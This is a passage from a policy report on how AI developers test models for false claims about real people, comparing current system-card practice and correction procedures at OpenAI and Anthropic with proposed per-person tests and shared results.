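| Shared names | No known results before a release | Pairs with separate records |
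| Well-known people | OpenAI: PersonQA and FActScore biographies | A limit on correct answers lost |
| Languages | Anthropic and Apertus: tests in several languages | The same person tested in each language |
| Release rule | No known limit for false claims about people | Limits for each level of severity |

System cards already use statistical tests to compare versions in other areas. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 does this for disallowed content and states that most declines from GPT-5.4 were not statistically significant. When one score looked low, OpenAI investigated and found that the test had wrongly counted harmless translation requests as violations. A lab would need to check a test of claims about people for similar errors.

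Usage policies mostly address misuse by users. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid people to use its services for defamation but don't limit what the model may invent when someone asks an innocent question. Correction procedures are more relevant. OpenAI has a correction form for false claims in ChatGPT's answers, and Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy lets people request a correction but warns that the complexity of its models may make one impossible.

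Neither company is known to publish how many people ask for a correction, how many of the claims it fixes, or how many come back in a later model. Neither company promises on its form to turn a reported claim into a test item. A developer that ran such a test could tell each person the result after every release, for example that the new model had not made the claim in 3,000 answers. Sharing the results would cost almost nothing extra, and people would no longer have to ask the chatbot about themselves to find out.
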